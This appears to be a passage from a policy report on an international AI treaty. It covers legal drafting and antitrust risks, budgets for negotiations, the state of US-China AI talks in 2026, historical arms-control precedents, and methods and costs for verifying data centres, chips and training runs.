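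Lawyers also need to examine other people's drafts quickly. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week as a draft bill from two members of Congress. Sixteen days later, Khan (2026) published a provision-by-provision analysis of OpenAI's text in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Congressional offices can't analyze every proposal this closely, and companies have plenty of lawyers to do it for them.

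Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down before a treaty exists. Under the US Sherman Act, competitors that agree to limit output or delay products can face criminal fines, prison sentences for executives, and private lawsuits for three times the damage. Arguing that the agreement was meant to protect the public is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is harmful.

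Each company can still legally slow down on its own, and companies can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular agreement, although a favourable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The safest option is for Congress to exempt specific safety measures, and lawyers could draft the exemption now for a few hundred thousand dollars. They would need to address European competition law separately.

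Opponents will also challenge the national laws that implement the treaty in court. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably covers AI algorithms but not a model's weights. They describe secrecy rules for AI research as a classic prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech in advance. US courts rarely allow such orders. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy is constitutional.

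Limits on chips and training runs would therefore be easier to defend than MIRI's ban on publishing or teaching certain research. A treaty can't override the US Constitution, so the Supreme Court could strike down the research ban. If it did so after ratification, the United States would still be in breach of the treaty, because a country can't use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. Lawyers should test the weakest provisions while negotiators can still change them.

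### What a legal team would cost

Lawyers' pay varies about as much as researchers' pay. In 2025, government lawyers on the ordinary US federal scale could earn at most $195,200, the same limit as for researchers, while large New York law firms paid base salaries from $225,000 for new lawyers to about $435,000 for those in their eighth year.

The budget below is for 30 professionals and 10 support staff who work on drafts, national laws and court cases. The lawyers' salaries come from those two scales, and the technical advisers earn the $300,000 assumed earlier for safety researchers. The remaining figures are assumptions.

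| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty and national-law specialists | 20 at $195,200 | $3.9M |
| Senior lawyers | 6 at $435,000 | $2.6M |
| Technical advisers | 4 at $300,000 | $1.2M |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 20% of the salaries above | $1.5M |
| Support staff | 10 at $150,000, including benefits | $1.5M |
| Offices and travel to negotiations | 30 at $60,000 | $1.8M |
| Advice on foreign law | 20 countries at $100,000 | $2.0M |
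| Outside lawyers for court cases | 4,000 hours at $1,500 | $6.0M |
| Total | | $20.6M |

This is about 1% of the highest estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026. Lawsuits are the least predictable cost. If they took 20,000 hours instead of 4,000, the total would be about $45 million.

Hiring lawyers should be much easier than hiring technical researchers, because the United States alone has about 1.3 million lawyers. A few dozen new jobs would not noticeably affect their pay. People who know both treaty law and AI are much rarer, so the budget puts technical advisers on the same team as the lawyers.

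A private team can give governments texts to work from and help countries that have few specialists, but it can't replace governments' own lawyers, who advise ministers and speak for their countries. VERTIC, a London nonprofit, already helps governments draft national laws for chemical and biological weapons treaties, free of charge. A second or third team might be useful, since comparing their drafts would reveal mistakes. Ten teams would cost over $200 million a year, and it is hard to see what the last few would do before governments start negotiating.

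### Whether more lawyers would speed it up

The time between signature and entry into force varies enormously.

| Treaty | Signed or opened for signature | In force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 months |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 months |
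| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | over 3 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | over 4 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not in force | over 30 years |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 | Not in force | over 2 years |

A shortage of lawyers doesn't explain these differences. START I took nine years of intermittent talks, and its entry into force was then delayed while the Soviet Union broke up and its successor states decided who would take on its obligations.

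The fastest treaty in the table, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that US-Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced no substantive results before the crisis. Nine months after it, the two countries had agreed on the treaty and a crisis hotline.

The US and China don't seem close to that point on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, wrote in July that binding US-China agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible at present. It expects the most important decisions to come from within each country, and sees talks as a way to improve safety on both sides without a treaty.

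The pace therefore depends on state consent, but early legal work can still matter a lot once governments are willing. In 1963 negotiators in Moscow finished the test ban in under two weeks, partly because the United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban the year before. Public International Law & Policy Group's *Paradigm Shift* describes how Woodrow Wilson's lawyers, academics and diplomats spent months before the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 on proposals that became the blueprint for the League of Nations. Despite this preparation, the Senate rejected the peace treaty in 1920 by seven votes, and the United States never joined the League.

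The clauses lawyers choose also affect how soon a treaty takes effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can delay it. An AI treaty that required ratification only by the United States, China and a few chip-producing countries could take effect much sooner, and others could join later. In the meantime, though, some countries outside the treaty might attract AI developers.

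Drafting will probably get cheaper as AI systems take over more of it. *Large Language Models and International Law* warns that states may try to corrupt the models' output by adding their preferred legal views to the training data. A negotiator would then need experienced lawyers to notice when a model's neutral-looking wording favours another country.

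## Diplomats and the negotiation of AI agreements

Lawyers can draft a treaty years in advance, but it has no effect until governments send diplomats to negotiate it. Diplomats find out what other countries would accept, trade concessions, and report to the leaders who decide. The most important talks on AI are between the United States and China. By early December 2026, these talks had produced a dialogue, a plan for an emergency channel and some statements of principle, but no limits on what either country may build.

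### What a negotiation needs

Before a negotiation, a country's leaders give their delegates a mandate, which sets out what they may offer and what they must refuse. Without one, delegates can explain their country's policy but can't change it. In the United States, officials also need the State Department's approval before they negotiate a binding agreement.

A negotiating delegation usually includes diplomats, lawyers, defence and intelligence officials, and technical advisers. If another country proposes a limit on training runs, the advisers have to work out quickly whether the limit would cover the most dangerous systems and whether anyone could detect a violation.

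Both sides in AI negotiations need to send people with similar expertise. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Brookings, the discussion drifted from the risks of AI to political and trade disputes.

Experts often meet before diplomats do. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how to detect nuclear tests. Their agreement led to formal talks on a test ban, which opened that October. It didn't settle the question, though, because new American data soon showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought.

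Talks among many countries also need a secretariat to organise meetings, circulate drafts and arrange translation, which at the United Nations covers six languages. Poorer countries need money to attend. A country with two diplomats covering every UN subject can't follow three working groups at once, and it has little reason to ratify a treaty it didn't help write.

### What a negotiating effort costs

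The closest American comparison is the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1996 nuclear test ban before it became part of the State Department in 1999. In its last years it had roughly 250 employees and a budget of about $40 million. In today's money, that is around $80 million, or about $320,000 per employee, close to the $350,000 that IFP assumed for staff at the US model-testing center.

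The example below covers one year of serious talks open to all countries. It includes one large government's team and the shared costs of the meetings. The cost per team member is IFP's figure, and everything else is an assumption.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| One government's negotiating team | 60 people at $350,000 | $21.0M |
| Technical studies for the team | – | $5.0M |
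| The team's travel | 30 people, 6 trips each, at $8,000 | $1.4M |
| Preparatory expert meetings | 6 at $500,000 | $3.0M |
| Secretariat | 25 people at $250,000 | $6.3M |
| Negotiating sessions, with interpreters | 3 at $3 million | $9.0M |
| Travel for poorer states | 100 states, 2 delegates each, 3 sessions, at $7,000 | $4.2M |
| Total | | $49.9M |

If ten governments had teams this size, the total would be about $300 million. Two governments negotiating only with each other would need no secretariat or travel fund and would spend about $67 million between them, or somewhat less because sessions for two delegations are cheaper to run. Either sum is small for a government, so a shortage of money is unlikely to hold up an AI treaty, although a particular foreign ministry may well have too few people who understand AI.

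### How long past negotiations took

| Agreement | Formal talks began | Text agreed | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | July 1963 | The Cuban Missile Crisis, and leaving out underground tests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | Soviet acceptance of inspections, and the end of the Cold War |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | Little delay, after the discovery of the ozone hole |
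| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol | 2009 | October 2016 | Later deadlines and money for poorer countries |

The test ban talks stalled over inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or secret tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The missile crisis gave both leaders a reason to settle, but they never resolved the dispute. They banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations from outside the other's territory, and kept testing underground.

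Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem and couldn't avoid it, because a country can make chemical weapons inside an ordinary-looking factory. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of short-notice inspections in 1987, and the United States dropped its demand to keep a small stockpile in 1991. Australia then circulated a complete compromise text in March 1992, and negotiators finished the treaty text within six months. The draft was useful because the two largest possessors of chemical weapons had already changed their positions.

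The Kigali Amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons, coolant gases that warm the climate. Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites it as an example of successful preparation because a US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed. Informal discussions alongside the official ones also let countries explore ideas without commitment. Still, the talks took seven years. The draft probably saved time at the end, but India and the Gulf states wouldn't accept limits until they had terms they liked.

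AI is more like chemical weapons than atmospheric nuclear tests, because much of what a treaty would limit happens inside ordinary-looking data centres. Inspections are therefore likely to be the hardest part of the negotiation again.

### The US-China talks

Official talks on AI risk lapsed after the Geneva meeting. Brookings traces their revival to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company wouldn't release the model publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

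President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

In September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and the talks left out US export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump seemed to expect even less from Xi's visit to Washington that week. Asked about AI, he said "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and added that China felt the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

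When the visit ended, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls them the AI Dialogue and says "in November 2026". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the new name. Berkowitz also notes a more serious gap, that nobody had explained what kinds of incident the channel was for or what each side would tell the other.

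Whether the dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. The word "next" suggests that the governments counted their September discussions as the first exchange. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that those discussions took place during trade consultations. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session for officials and experts.

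After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on superintelligence but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

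Bessent gave a more definite account the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. "Involved" could describe an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds or one who spends an hour checking it.

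Trump's statements don't quite contradict each other, because a government can reject worldwide rules and still want to communicate directly with Beijing. But none of them is a mandate to negotiate limits on AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

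Even people who support the talks disagree about their purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants them to produce agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyberattacks and the theft of models. The Brookings article argues that both goals are too ambitious for now. It recommends regular exchanges between government experts on testing and safeguards, with neither side asking for anything in return, and advises against aiming for a binding treaty.

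The modest approach has a good chance of surviving the next trade dispute, because neither side gives anything up. But it doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is that a country that fears falling behind may learn better ways to test its models and still race to build them. Regular meetings would be most valuable if they helped officials find out whether the other government also fears losing control of AI, because a treaty could work only if both governments do.

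### The United Nations and other forums

The UN General Assembly set up two processes on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither process deals with military AI.

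The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can work without American support, and an agreed account of the evidence would help diplomats who have no experts of their own. But an agreement on frontier AI without the United States would have little effect, because so many of the leading developers are American.

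When the General Assembly met again in September 2026, Xi was in Washington for the summit that produced the incident channel. The Assembly can create panels and debate principles, but its resolutions don't oblige countries to limit AI. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the UN also lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI. It concludes that no international body has yet made substantial progress on governing AI.

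In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Xi took up the subject at a conference there in July 2026, calling for shared rules and technical standards. Many developing countries may like the idea if it brings them access to AI. The United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese-led organisation as a regulator, and Brookings recommends keeping the proposal separate from the bilateral talks. China was left out of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies launched in 2024.

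On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The signatories can't commit their employers or governments, but the request is practical for diplomats because experts from several countries could begin work on the tools before anyone agrees to use them.

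### What private money can pay for

Donors can pay for track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, held before or alongside official ones. Participants can explore a compromise without committing their governments, then brief officials at home. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. At their Beijing meeting in 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

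A three-day meeting of 40 people might cost $500,000, with $200,000 for travel, $150,000 for the venue and interpreters, and $150,000 for staff to prepare it. Six a year would cost $3 million. Beyond some point, extra meetings would mostly bring the same people together more often, because few experts have both technical knowledge and their government's trust.

It is hard to know how much these meetings achieve. Participants who agree on a statement may have agreed before they arrived, and governments rarely say which outside ideas they used. The clearest successes come from technical projects. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The project showed that the Soviet government would accept some foreign monitoring on its territory, which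 many people in Washington had doubted. Governments took another ten years to finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

Private advisers can also help countries that have few specialists. When small island states entered the climate talks around 1990, a group of London lawyers, later called FIELD, advised them and in some cases joined their delegations. A country may appoint anyone as a delegate, so a small state could take an AI researcher to the Global Dialogue. Training is also cheap. At $8,000 each, a two-week course for 100 diplomats would cost $800,000.

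In the example budget, private donors could plausibly pay for the technical studies, the expert meetings and travel for delegates from poorer states, which together cost $12.2 million. They could pay for the travel through a UN trust fund, so that the delegates wouldn't depend directly on a donor with an interest in the result.

Only governments can issue a mandate, make binding promises, share secret intelligence, change export controls or admit inspectors to a military site. The law also limits how far private citizens can go:

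- The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for unauthorised US citizens to deal with a foreign government in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have brought only two cases, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction. Ordinary academic exchanges carry little risk, but a donor shouldn't offer Beijing terms on Washington's behalf.
- The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States at a foreign government's request or direction to register, with some exceptions.
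- US export controls can apply to technical knowledge as well as to goods. Published research is generally exempt, but an unpublished method for securing a model's weights might not be.
- China requires foreign nonprofits to register or find an approved Chinese partner before they operate there.

US law also bars outsiders from topping up federal employees' salaries for their government work. Universities and some nonprofits can lend staff to a federal agency and keep paying them, if the agency agrees to take them. This is probably the easiest way for a donor to put more AI experts in a US delegation.

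### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding limits on frontier AI are close to impossible at present, and that a serious AI crisis may be needed to change this. A crisis leaves less time for decisions and makes them harder for opponents to block. The paper therefore recommends drafting agreements now, and setting up emergency channels and contacts between experts.

According to Chatham House, a useful draft has a fixed core of obligations and separate parts that negotiators can choose between to suit the crisis. A draft written for a loss of control over an AI system might be little help after a biological attack. Chatham House also recommends crisis exercises, in which officials practise making decisions with incomplete information.

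The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 is good evidence that preparation can speed up treaty-making. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents and helping other countries in 1984 and 1985. In the summer of 1986, experts turned them into two treaties in about four weeks. Governments adopted both in September, and the one on reporting accidents took effect in October.

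However, these treaties required little of governments because they cover reporting and assistance, not how to build or run a reactor. Governments adopted a convention on nuclear safety only in 1994, and it left each country in charge of its own plants. An AI crisis could similarly produce a good warning system within months but leave AI development as unrestricted as before.

Covid-19 is a less encouraging example. Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, after the disease had killed millions of people, and adopted it only in May 2025. The United States had withdrawn from the talks by then. Even after years of negotiation, governments still disagreed about who should pay and who should benefit, and they left the most disputed part, on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, for a later annex.

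The case against spending much on diplomacy is that diplomats can't offer enough to overcome the US-China rivalry. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them itself. They also write that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A crisis could intensify the rivalry. If an AI system disabled an American power grid and the attack seemed to come from China, Washington might respond by developing its own military AI faster.

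*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, worked together to prevent accidental nuclear war because both knew how bad it would be. American and Chinese leaders don't yet share such a clear fear about AI. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts told reporters that its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

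The rivalry argument is a convincing reason not to pay for a large treaty conference now, since the delegates would have nothing to offer. It is a much weaker reason not to fund preparation at $12 million a year, which is under 1% of the highest estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026. Some of that work would be useful even without a treaty. The incident channel, for example, needs a list of events that each side should report, a form for the first message, and people on both sides who have practised using it. American and Chinese experts could draft and test all of this in track-two meetings for a few million dollars, then offer it to their governments.

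## Verification and the cost of a treaty organisation

Verification covers the methods by which parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. Disputes over it kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. An AI treaty with limits like those in MIRI's draft would need to check four things:

- large data centres, including where they are and who runs them
- chip stocks, to find out whether any chips are missing
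- training runs, to see whether any exceeds the agreed limit
- restricted research, such as work on banned training methods

Data centres and chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. A training run is harder to check, because from outside the building it can look much like a model serving customers. Research is the hardest to check, because a small team can do some of it on a whiteboard.

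### The main methods

| Method | What it can detect | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy monitoring | Large data centres | None for satellites; grid data for power use | In use now |
| Chip supply records | Production, sales and missing chips | Records of manufacturers and sellers | Partly ready |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips, and how they are connected | Entry to the site | Ready for counting chips |
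| Hardware-based checks | What the chips are computing | Devices inside or beside the chips | Mostly at the research stage |
| Whistleblower reports | Secret sites and banned research | A safe way for staff to reach inspectors | Depends on each country's laws |

Large data centres are hard to hide. Analysts can spot the cooling equipment and substations in satellite images, and infrared sensors can pick up the waste heat. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. But 1,000 of these chips draw only about 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories. Running at half speed, they would reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 23 days.

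Chip records could help inspectors detect smaller sites. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its sales would be a good starting point. Inspectors could compare the chips sold with the chips they find at declared sites, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A gap would mean that chips are missing, but inspectors would still have to find them. Some chips are already missing. The think tank CNAS has estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own chips, and outsiders would depend on Beijing for those records.

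Inspectors inside a data centre can check serial numbers, install cameras and interview staff. They can also examine the cables, because chips need very fast connections to train a large model together. Countries have accepted close inspection before. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

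On-site inspection fails when a country hides a site or refuses entry. By June 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had been shut out of Iran's bombed nuclear sites for almost a year. IAEA (2026) reported that it could no longer verify what had happened to 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. An arms control expert said Iran may also have moved uranium enrichment equipment to a secret location (Defense One, *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?*, 2026). Experts in the same article said that better satellite images and AI help inspectors but can't replace visits.

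IFP describes several hardware-based checks meant to show what the chips are doing. A meter could record changes in a data centre's power use, which differ between types of work. Security features inside a chip could confirm what it has been running. A trusted AI system could read confidential files, report only whether the company broke the agreement, and then wipe its memory.

Inspectors could also repeat a small part of the computation. One version of this spot check has four steps:

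1. While training a model, the company regularly saves a copy and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of it, which would expose any later change to the copy.
2. The inspectors choose some of the intervals between copies at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals.
4. If the results don't match the fingerprints, the company did something other than what it declared.

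If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false, *n* random checks will catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 1% are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. The method doesn't cover chips the inspectors don't know about. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would have to allow small mismatches, which a cheater might exploit.

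Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about banned research. After the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, it secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An AI treaty could offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum, and let inspectors interview researchers abroad. But people in countries that punish leaks may stay silent, and inspectors would have to identify false reports, including some from competitors.

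Using several methods makes cheating much riskier. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret data centre, together they would have an 87.5% chance. In practice the methods wouldn't be fully independent, because a country that can hide a building from satellites can probably also buy chips through front companies.

### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector in a data centre could learn things that would be very valuable to a competitor, such as how a lab trains its models or how to steal the models' weights. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have even more to hide. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves a country is complying may also make it less secure. The concern is reasonable, since American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections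 in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government in the 1990s.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem through managed access. During a short-notice inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers, but must then show in another way that it is complying. AI inspectors could similarly count chips and check cables without reading any files.

To check what the chips in a data centre are computing, Harack and colleagues propose installing simple devices there that are used only for verification. A separate data centre, which both sides had checked, would analyse the results without revealing the underlying data. Each side would worry that the other had hidden spying equipment in the devices. One remedy is to deliver a hundred identical devices and let the host choose fifty at random to take apart. This gives some confidence in the other fifty, though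 the inspection could miss a very well hidden flaw.

Military AI is the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues think countries can verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited degree today, and to a limited degree after five years of serious work. Negotiators could exempt military sites, as they did in the Council of Europe convention, but then a government could move a banned training run onto an army base. An exemption would be safer if it capped the number of military chips, and if countries built their other AI data centres well away from sensitive sites so that inspectors didn't have to go near those sites.

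### What existing treaty bodies cost

The best-known estimates of what an international AI organisation would cost come from *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), published by the legal affairs site Lawfare. Justin Curl compared the budgets of 20 international organisations and derived a cost range for each job an AI organisation might do.

| Job | Estimated cost per year |
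|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5M to $50M |
| Political coordination | $50M to $500M |
| Enforcing standards | $50M to $500M |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100M to $1B |
| Joint research | $1B to $10B |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1B to $10B |

A scientific panel is cheap because it needs no laboratories or inspectors. The UN's climate panel costs about $10 million a year and depends on volunteers, who publish major reports every five to seven years. Curl expects an AI panel to cost more, because it would have to report more often and pay its experts.

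The top of each range is ten times the bottom, which is too imprecise for planning a budget. Three existing bodies allow a closer check on the cost of enforcement: the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the CTBTO, which monitors for nuclear tests.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Verification work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442M regular, €759M in total | about 2,500 | over 3,000 field activities at more than 1,300 sites |
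| OPCW | €83M | about 100 enforcing the convention | about 240 industrial inspections a year before Covid-19 |
| CTBTO | about $130M | about 300 | a network of 337 monitoring facilities |

The IAEA's budget comes from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, its staff total from The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, and its field activities from an IAEA summary of 2024. The OPCW's budget comes from Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), and its staff figure and the size of the test ban network come from Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The CTBTO can't carry out on-site inspections until the test ban takes effect.

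All three regular budgets fall within Curl's range for enforcement. At the exchange rate Deutsch used, about $1.10 to the euro, the OPCW costs $91 million and the IAEA's regular budget is about $485 million. But the IAEA also promotes nuclear medicine and reactor safety, and nuclear verification normally takes about two-fifths of its regular budget, or around $190 million.

The IAEA reports that in 2023 its inspectors carried out 3,136 field verifications and spent 14,302 days in the field, about 4.6 days for each verification. The agency also maintained 1,376 cameras, collected 600 environmental samples and bought 1,768 satellite images. The whole verification budget works out to roughly $13,000 per day in the field, but most of it pays for work done elsewhere, such as analysing samples and checking countries' records.

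Sources give different numbers of inspectors. The headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350, while The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* gives 800, which probably includes analysts and technicians. If 350 is right, each inspector spends an average of 41 days a year in the field.

### The cost of inspecting data centres

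An AI inspectorate that visited each of 500 data centres four times a year, for example, would make 2,000 visits a year. Each visit would take five inspectors two days, or ten inspector-days, about twice the IAEA average, because a large data centre holds so many chips. The visits would take 20,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector spent 50 days a year in the field, the inspectorate would need 400 inspectors.

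The IAEA and OPCW pay inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The example assumes a salary of $250,000, plus $50,000 for benefits and $50,000 for training and offices. The example's other figures are also assumptions, except for the chip rent.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
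| Inspectors | 400 at $350,000 | $140.0M |
| Analysts, technicians and managers | 400 at $250,000 | $100.0M |
| Travel | 10,000 trips at $5,000 | $50.0M |
| Cameras, seals and meters | $300,000 per site, replaced every five years | $30.0M |
| Laboratory tests for tampered chips | one per visit at $5,000 | $10.0M |
| Computers for spot checks | 512 chips all year at $3 an hour | $13.5M |
| Satellite images and trade data | – | $20.0M |
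| Total | | $363.5M |

This is in the upper part of Curl's range. Staff, travel and laboratory tests come to $15,000 per inspector-day, close to the IAEA's $13,000, so the estimate is at least plausible. The two assumptions that matter most are the number of sites and the number of visits. Changing them gives these annual totals, rounded to the nearest $10 million:

| Sites | One visit a year | Four visits a year | Twelve visits a year |
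|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50M | $100M | $220M |
| 500 | $140M | $360M | $960M |
| 2,000 | $450M | $1,350M | $3,750M |

The number of sites would depend largely on which data centres negotiators required countries to declare. MIRI's draft covers any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which would include many universities and small companies. Raising the threshold to 1,000 chips would reduce the cost, but 1,000 chips are enough to break the training limit in under a month. Requiring owners to move their chips into fewer, larger data centres would save money without raising the threshold, though the owners would have to pay for the move.

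At some point, frequent visits also become worse value than permanent inspectors. Twelve visits a year to one site cost $1.8 million, about the same as five inspectors living there all year, who would notice more, as the Americans did at the Soviet missile factory.

Raising inspectors' salaries from $130,000, the top of the current range, to $250,000 would add a relatively modest $58 million a year to the inspectorate's costs, which is worth paying for inspectors who understand what they are looking at. Matching a $1 million salary would double the whole budget, but most inspectors wouldn't need to be AI researchers. Network engineers and data centre technicians could do much of the work.

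The IAEA has reduced routine visits to countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. An AI inspectorate could do the same after a few years, if reliable devices took over some of the checking. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. They recommend monitoring AI continuously and sending inspectors mainly when something looks wrong, with unusual computing activity triggering some inspections automatically. In earlier treaties, governments were often unwilling to accuse a country that a great power protected.

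### Who would pay

Most treaty bodies get most of their money from assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that members must pay. Members can also make voluntary contributions, and some organisations charge fees. Curl argues that an AI organisation should be able to do its core work even if all voluntary contributions stopped, because its decisions are likely to anger the United States or China.

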